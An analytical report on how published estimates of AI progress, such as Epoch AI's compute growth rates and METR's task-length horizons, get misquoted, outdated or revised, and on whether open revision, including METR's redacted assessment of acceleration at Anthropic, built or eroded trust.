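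- The World Economic Forum's *How much energy is needed to power your ChatGPT conversation?*, a video page, attributes the doubling to unnamed "experts".
- eTrade for all's *AI and energy* is a repost of the article by Kemene and colleagues. It was still online in June 2026 on the website of a partnership led by the UN's trade and development agency.

None of these passages cites a study, so readers can't check the figure. They also apply it to all of AI's computing, a quantity OpenAI had excluded, rather than to single training runs. Someone planning electricity supply would expect computing power to grow about 160-fold in two years at this rate, compared with 25-fold at the 5x a year that Epoch AI gives for training compute.

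### A claim of 44x a year

The consultancy site Tech Jack Solutions reported in *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) that frontier training compute had grown about 44x a year since 2023, up from 3.8x a year before then. It credited Epoch AI but noted that it had no working link to the source.

Epoch AI's own figures are far below 44x. Its dashboard gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, and a summary of findings by Epoch AI adds a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch AI has also published 4.4x a year for AI models in general since 2010. The 44x could be this figure with the decimal point missing, but this is a guess.

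The claim also fails a simple check. Training GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Three years of growth at 44x a year would bring the largest training run to 1.7×10³⁰ FLOP. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need about a century to do that much computing.

The report also gives two different growth rates for compute. Its opening lines describe compute as growing 44 times *faster* than before, which would mean about 167x a year, while its list of takeaways gives 44x a year. A label on the page marks the evidence as weak, but the headline omits this warning.

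Tech Jack Solutions then published *The 44x Problem* (2026), a longer article based on the figure. It advised companies on complying with the EU's AI Act and reported that the number of models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP had jumped from 12 to more than 30 in twelve days. It added that with growth of 44x a year, new ones might arrive weekly, and warned that companies still using the count of 12 were working from outdated data. But Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by June 2025, a count that Longterm Wiki repeats, so the jump probably came from the site's notes and not from new models. The article did raise the possibility that Epoch AI had changed its method.

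In June the site covered another Epoch AI figure, the seven-month doubling of global computing capacity. It reported the rate correctly but added that the data covered only 10% to 20% of the total. That caveat applies to Epoch AI's list of large computing clusters, while the seven-month figure comes from chip sales.

### What official documents cite

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by dozens of governments and published in February 2026, puts growth in training compute at about 5x a year, based on 2025 data from Epoch AI. That matches Epoch AI's dashboard as of November 2026, though the dashboard gives an interval instead of a single rate.

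The report's passage on time horizons combines a recent level with an older growth rate. It says AI systems complete 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time, which is close to METR's November 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. It then says task length has doubled every seven months "in recent years". METR's faster rates were only days or weeks old when the report appeared, so the report's editors had little chance to use them.

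The report then projects that, if the trend continues, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. These dates depend on the doubling time used. A half-hour horizon in November 2025 would reach three working days in early 2029 if it doubled every seven months, or in late 2027 if it doubled every 4.2 months, the figure AISI calculated for the same success rate. METR's 80% horizon had already reached several hours by May 2026.

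A dated report doesn't become wrong when a later estimate replaces one of its figures, and the next edition is the natural place to update the figure. Readers can compare the report's versions on arXiv to see whether the editors changed this passage.

Laws with compute thresholds raise a different problem because they set an amount of computation, not a growth rate. A revised growth rate doesn't make the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold out of date, but it changes the number of models expected to exceed it. The AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes.

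President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A year later, the EA Crux Project's entry still listed the order's threshold as an example of Epoch AI's real-world impact.

### Sorting the uses

| Use | Figure | Category |
|---|---|---|
| PBS, headline | Text could run out as early as 2026 | Current, without the range |
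| O'Brien, on the 2022 paper | High-quality text runs out by 2026 | Outdated but dated |
| EA Crux Project, on Epoch AI | High-quality text runs out in the mid-2020s | Outdated and presented as current |
| Longterm Wiki | 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text | Garbled |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Task length doubles every seven months | Current as an average since 2019 |
| AI Directory | Current models manage one-hour tasks | Outdated and presented as current |
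| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | AI over three times more capable each year | Garbled |
| Ammanath | Computing power doubles every 100 days | Outdated and presented as current |
| Tech Jack Solutions | Training compute grows 44x a year | Garbled |

Some of these calls are close. Ammanath's figure could also count as garbled, if it came from OpenAI, because OpenAI measured single training runs.

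### How figures change on the way

Rounding errors in a growth rate compound over time. Human Progress' *Training Computation of Notable AI Has Doubled Every Six Months* quotes the doubling time in its title from Our World in Data, a statistics website. According to the same passage, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times more computation than AlexNet did 11 years earlier, which implies a doubling every five months. Doubling every six months would have produced only about 4 million-fold growth. Part of the gap arises because the two models were among the largest of their time, while the six-month figure describes notable models in general.

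Other rounding is harmless. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Epoch AI's "4–5x" as "around 4.5x per year since 2010", close to the 4.4x that Epoch AI reports for that period.

People tend to drop conditions and dates when they shorten a text, as happened with the condition in O'Brien's story. Anyone who copies from a headline starts with the least information. The period a rate covers is just as easily lost, and it is the main difference between METR's seven-month doubling time for time horizons and the faster rates METR has published.

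A citation can also become outdated while its link still works. In December 2025, Epoch AI's dashboard showed AI chip performance per dollar improving 1.37x a year. By November 2026, the same page showed 1.49x. Epoch had also replaced growth in the total stock of Nvidia chips, at 2.3x a year, with growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, at 2.5x. A report that cited the older figures now sends readers to a page that seems to contradict it. Giving the date of access helps, and linking to a saved copy helps more.

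But automatic copies can also contain errors. In February 2026, Longterm Wiki saved a copy of Epoch AI's December dashboard. The copy lists training compute as growing "100000.0 x/year", and its other rates are also absurd and share a pattern.

| Quantity | Saved copy | Epoch AI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 100,000x a year | 5x |
| Total computing power of Nvidia chips | 199.5x a year | 2.3x |
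| Chip performance per dollar | 23.4x a year | 1.37x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1,000% a year | 3x |

Each wrong number is 10 raised to the power of the right one. The dashboard lets readers switch between yearly factors and powers of ten, so the copying program probably copied the page when the conversion had been applied to the wrong value.

Software that summarises the copy might repeat the claim that computing power grows 100,000-fold every year, which a person would recognise as impossible. Longterm Wiki gave the copy a credibility rating of four out of five based on Epoch AI's reputation, not on a check of the numbers. Five other entries on the wiki cite the copy.

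## Judging whether open revision built or eroded trust

Old figures stay in circulation, so many readers see two or three versions of the same estimate. Some take the change as a sign of care, and others decide that nobody knows the answer. If doubt is the usual reaction, Epoch AI and METR lose trust each time they correct themselves in public, which gives them a reason to do it less.

### Three things people call trust

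People can keep citing a number they doubt because nothing better exists, or trust an organisation while ignoring one of its results. Judging whether open revision built or eroded trust therefore requires separate evidence of trust and of use.

| | What would show a change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a number | Readers rate its accuracy before and after a revision, or forecasters give it less weight | Doubt may come from AI becoming harder to measure |
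| Trust in an organisation | People believe its next claim, especially one they can't check | Companies and governments may have few alternatives |
| Continued use | Citations before and after a revision, compared with those of a figure nobody revised | Interest in AI is growing, so most counts rise anyway |

Suppose newspapers cite a figure 100 times in the six months before its author revises it and 150 times in the six months after, while citations of a similar, unrevised figure rise from 100 to 200. Citations of the revised figure rose, but they were a quarter lower than they would have been without the revision.

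### What experiments found

Psychologists have tested how people react to uncertain numbers, changed forecasts and self-critical researchers, though not with AI figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some texts gave only a number, while others added a range or a phrase saying it was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less, and the phrases caused most of this drop in trust.

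Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a numeric range. The range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in its source. So Epoch AI would probably have lost little trust by printing the 80% level beside its 2026 to 2032 range for when text would run out. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is far wider than the margin on most official statistics, so readers may react to it more strongly.

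A range shows in advance that a number could be wrong, whereas a revision changes a number that people have already used. In five studies in *Forecasting forecasts*, Hohle and Teigen (2015) told participants about experts who estimated the risk of events such as landslides and earthquakes and later raised or lowered their estimates. In every study, participants expected the next estimate to move further in the same direction. They still expected this when they first considered the reasons for the revision, and when different experts had made the two forecasts, as Hohle and Teigen (2019) found in *When probabilities change*.

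Participants were wrong to expect this if the experts were good forecasters. An expert who already expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it today, so

expected next estimate, given what is known today = today's estimate

Epoch AI's dates for running out of text show how the expectation can mislead. They moved from 2024 to 2028 and then to about 2029, each time later. A reader who expected another delay would have been surprised in September 2025, when Epoch AI wrote that public text might run out before 2027. (The definition of the stock also changed along the way.)

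METR's estimate of the doubling time for recent models has fallen at each update, from 143 days to 109 and then 89. This could mean that METR reacts too slowly to new evidence, but two moves in a row would go in the same direction half the time by chance. The estimate could also have fallen because AI progress sped up.

Whether a range narrows or widens may also affect trust. In a conference poster, Lohre (2015) reported that people trusted forecasters who narrowed their ranges more than those who widened them. METR's March correction narrowed the interval for Opus 4.6 from 6–98 hours to 5–66 hours, while Epoch AI's range for when text would run out widened from about two years to six. If the poster's result carries over, Epoch AI risked more of its readers' trust, although its old range was too narrow and the wider one was more honest.

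*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) comes closest to testing the effect of a correction, in two studies with 702 participants. Participants judged researchers who did or didn't criticise their own work and commit to reforming it. They found self-correcting researchers more trustworthy and credible, and were more willing to engage with their science. In the second study, most of the difference came from the researchers who showed no self-criticism, which suggests self-correction protects a reputation more than it improves one. Committing to reforms helped and rejecting them hurt, regardless of the reforms' size.

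### When a president used revisions against an agency

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its monthly employment figures on a published schedule. It updates its first estimate twice as more employers answer its survey, and checks the total against tax records once a year. On 1 August 2025 it cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000, to 19,000 and 14,000. BLS called these revisions larger than normal.

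President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. He claimed that the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

A clear schedule and a known cause didn't protect McEntarfer, but they did help others defend her, because BLS keeps its earlier estimates and anyone could check how often it had made similar revisions. The case also shows why the three kinds of trust should be judged separately. Trump cited a revised number to attack the agency, while investors and the Federal Reserve kept using that number. Because the accusation came from a politician unhappy with the result, the case isn't evidence that routine revisions make the public distrust an agency.

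Of the three AI measurement organisations, AISI is the most exposed to this kind of attack because it is part of a government, whereas no minister can dismiss the directors of METR or Epoch AI.

### How METR handled its mistake

METR published the date, cause and size of its March 2026 correction. The researcher who explained the fix acknowledged that finding one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others".

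The researcher tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including a curve that an outsider, Gus Hamilton, had already fitted to METR's public data. The researcher then left out one family of related tasks at a time and checked how well several of the methods predicted a model's results on the omitted tasks. The most accurate one gave every AI model's curve the same slope, which is not the method METR uses for its chart.

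The correction made METR's most quoted figures less impressive, which is evidence against the suspicion that METR looks only for errors whose correction would make progress seem faster. It also raised the less quoted 80% horizons.

A sceptic could object that METR kept 12 hours on its chart as the horizon of Opus 4.6. In the same post, four of the methods put it between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after an adjustment for errors in task lengths. The researcher warned readers not to rely on these lower figures because the right size of adjustment was so uncertain, which is a fair reason to leave the chart alone. Still, someone who sees only the chart won't learn that METR's own analysis pointed to a figure about a third lower.

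Outsiders can redo METR's statistics, but they can't inspect most of its tasks or run a new model on them, because those tasks are private.

### What critics and users did next

In most of the individual cases available, people kept using METR's data after the correction. In May 2026 AISI compared its cyber results with a doubling time it had calculated from METR's results. The AI Futures Project still built its forecasts partly on time horizons, and MIT Technology Review covered METR's new chart in November. There seems to be no survey of METR's readers from before and after the correction, and no count of citations around that date.

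Critics also relied on METR having published enough data for outsiders to test. Lee used the data to question the recent speed-up, and Nguyen and Fithian used it to question METR's scale of difficulty. Neither criticism depended on METR having made a mistake in its curve fitting.

These cases are good evidence of continued use but weaker evidence of trust. No other measure of AI's ability to complete long tasks has as long a record, so even readers who doubt METR's numbers may have to discuss them.

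Readers can also ignore the caveats that come with an open revision. In 2025 METR found that experienced open-source programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. It then began a new experiment, but METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't measure working time well for people who ran several AI agents at once.

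METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more by then, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were soon posting that a follow-up study had found an 18% productivity boost. Some readers took the raw number as a finding even though METR had openly downgraded the result.

### How Epoch AI's practice differs

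Epoch AI explains its major revisions, as it did when its projected date for training text running out moved by four years, but it often replaces the live figures on its website without explanation. A reader who follows an old citation and finds a different number can't tell whether Epoch AI added data, changed its method or fixed an error.

Most readers never notice such a change, so it doesn't affect their trust in Epoch AI. The experiments by Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that readers who do notice could lose trust, because people think less of researchers who seem unwilling to criticise their own work. A dated line beside each figure, giving the old value and the reason for the change, would remove most of that risk.

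Use of Epoch AI's work grew after it replaced its best-known projection in June 2024. Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and its website had 4.3 times as many users. But interest in AI also grew quickly over the same period, and without a comparable organisation that revised nothing, nobody can say whether the revision helped or hurt.

Epoch AI also asked people who use its work how it had helped them. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI wrote that "Epoch is highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a major funder of Epoch AI, said his organisation often uses numbers from its reports to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the capabilities index to set the rate of software progress in a forecasting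 model. Epoch AI chose which answers to publish, and none of the published answers mentions a revision.

### Other reasons to distrust Epoch AI

Some distrust of Epoch AI comes from OpenAI's involvement in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, rather than from revisions. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

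After complaints in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. He said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check the results.

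Epoch AI's late disclosure about FrontierMath gives readers a better reason for distrust than any revised growth rate. A revision shows that an estimate was uncertain, but the late disclosure meant that people judged a benchmark without knowing who had paid for it or who had seen the answers. It also makes the effect of revisions on trust harder to measure, because someone who became wary of Epoch AI in 2025 may have been reacting to FrontierMath.

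Epoch AI has since started publishing its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. When it reported on the benchmark's hardest tier, it disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned that tier too. The tier has 50 problems, 20 of them in a private set for checking results. In the terms used by Altenmüller and colleagues, these changes are reforms rather than just self-criticism, but Epoch AI made them only after others had exposed the problem.

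Ties between the organisations may also cause doubt. In January 2026 Epoch AI's four board members included Ajeya Cotra, who was working at METR by March. Readers who already suspect that the field is too small and close-knit may find this more troubling than a revised doubling time.

### A revision that outsiders can't check

METR's assessment of Anthropic raises the same questions under much less open conditions. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal records at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

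The assessment raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of how much its progress had sped up, a factor of 1.7 reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Several other estimates are now circulating.

| Speed-up at Anthropic | What the estimate uses |
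|---|---|
| Less than 2x | Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 |
| 1.97x | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version of that report |
| 1.7x | Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's version of the capabilities index |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | METR's other reasonable analyses of the same index |
| 1.4x | METR's analysis with models from all developers |
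| About 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) | METR's overall judgement, including evidence that Anthropic redacted |

The 1.4x figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To explain the lower result, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

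The step from 1.7x to 1.9x is small beside these ranges. METR attributes it to new data, but outsiders can't rerun the old method on data that Anthropic keeps private. Zvi points out that METR's chart includes points for unreleased models, and that without them a reader could see one jump in ability rather than a lasting acceleration. The strongest evidence for a change in trend therefore comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR didn't ask to use the models and worked from Anthropic's records and interviews instead.

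### What Anthropic withheld, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

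METR's earlier work with companies was easier to check. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 before publication, although METR (2026) wrote the first draft and approved the final version.

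Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work," he wrote, but he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and make the risks worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given a similar reason, describing outside evaluators as a way for the company to be accountable for information it can't publish.

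The argument is strong for training methods but weaker for results, because a rival who learns that Anthropic's algorithms improved by some factor still has to work out how. Anthropic also had other interests, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

Six weeks earlier, in the personal post *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued against depending on private evidence, writing that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could simply confirm or reject, so an evaluator's verdict depends on contested methods as well as hidden facts.

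Anthropic's August risk report shows what the public can miss when it sees only a summary. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Outsiders would not have known about this difference if METR had not had access to both versions. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

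### What a record of open revision is worth

If readers can't see the evidence, they have to judge METR instead. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled. The reader also believes that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. After METR reports a doubling, the probability becomes

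(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

If the reader thinks METR is less reliable, with rates of 60% and 40%, the result is 39%, so the report barely changes the reader's estimate. A reader who could inspect the evidence would rely much less on these guesses about METR's reliability.

A record of open revision helps set those rates. Readers who watched METR correct an error that had made its headline results look better have some reason to think it would also report an unwelcome finding about Anthropic. METR has also publicly disagreed with the company, saying in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). METR kept both the original and updated versions of that review online.

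The March correction shows that METR can repair a statistical method, but the November assessment depended on interpreting internal documents and interviews, and METR's team didn't fully agree on what the evidence meant. It is somewhat reassuring that the team reached its conclusion despite not having expected much acceleration.

Readers may be able to check more under METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic. Six METR employees now have equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of details such as customer data and model architecture. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the November assessment, so that assessment's heavier redactions don't show how the new arrangement will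 work.

### Did revision erode trust or build it?

The strongest argument that open revision eroded trust starts with the confusion it causes. Each revision leaves another number in circulation, and people misquote some of these numbers, as they did with the 18% productivity figure. The experiments suggest that stating uncertainty slightly reduces trust in a number and that readers see a trend in any pair of estimates. Revisions also give opponents material for attacks, as BLS found. When Epoch AI changes a live figure without saying why, even a friendly reader can't tell an update from a mistake.

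The opposing case relies on people who know the work well. Outside researchers used METR's open data to find weaknesses, and METR adopted one outsider's curve among its alternatives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project brought their dates forward after the Anthropic assessment even though they couldn't see most of the evidence, and people don't usually change their forecasts on the word of an organisation they distrust. Brinsa and Zvi both regretted the redactions but treated them as Anthropic's decision, not as a reason to doubt METR.

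On that evidence, open revision didn't noticeably reduce specialists' confidence in METR, and it gave them better grounds for that confidence. The evidence doesn't show that METR gained trust because it revised openly. Those specialists may have trusted METR already, or may have found that the November result agreed with what they expected, as Zvi did. Anthropic's decision to give METR more access also followed a year of security incidents and a pledge by AI companies to work with outside auditors. For Epoch AI, the evidence shows growing use but little about trust. Nobody has measured how the general public reacts to revisions by either organisation.

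An experiment could fill that gap. Researchers could show one group METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6, a second group the original and the corrected estimate, and a third group both estimates with an explanation of the error. Each group would then rate the number, rate METR and decide whether to use the figure in a short report. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

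people per group = 15.7 / d²

The effects of stated uncertainty were small, so a sensible target is to detect an effect of d = 0.1, which requires about 1,570 people per group, or 4,700 in all. There may not be that many officials and forecasters who use METR's chart. To study them, researchers would have to record how far each person's forecast moves after a new METR estimate and check whether it moves less after a correction.
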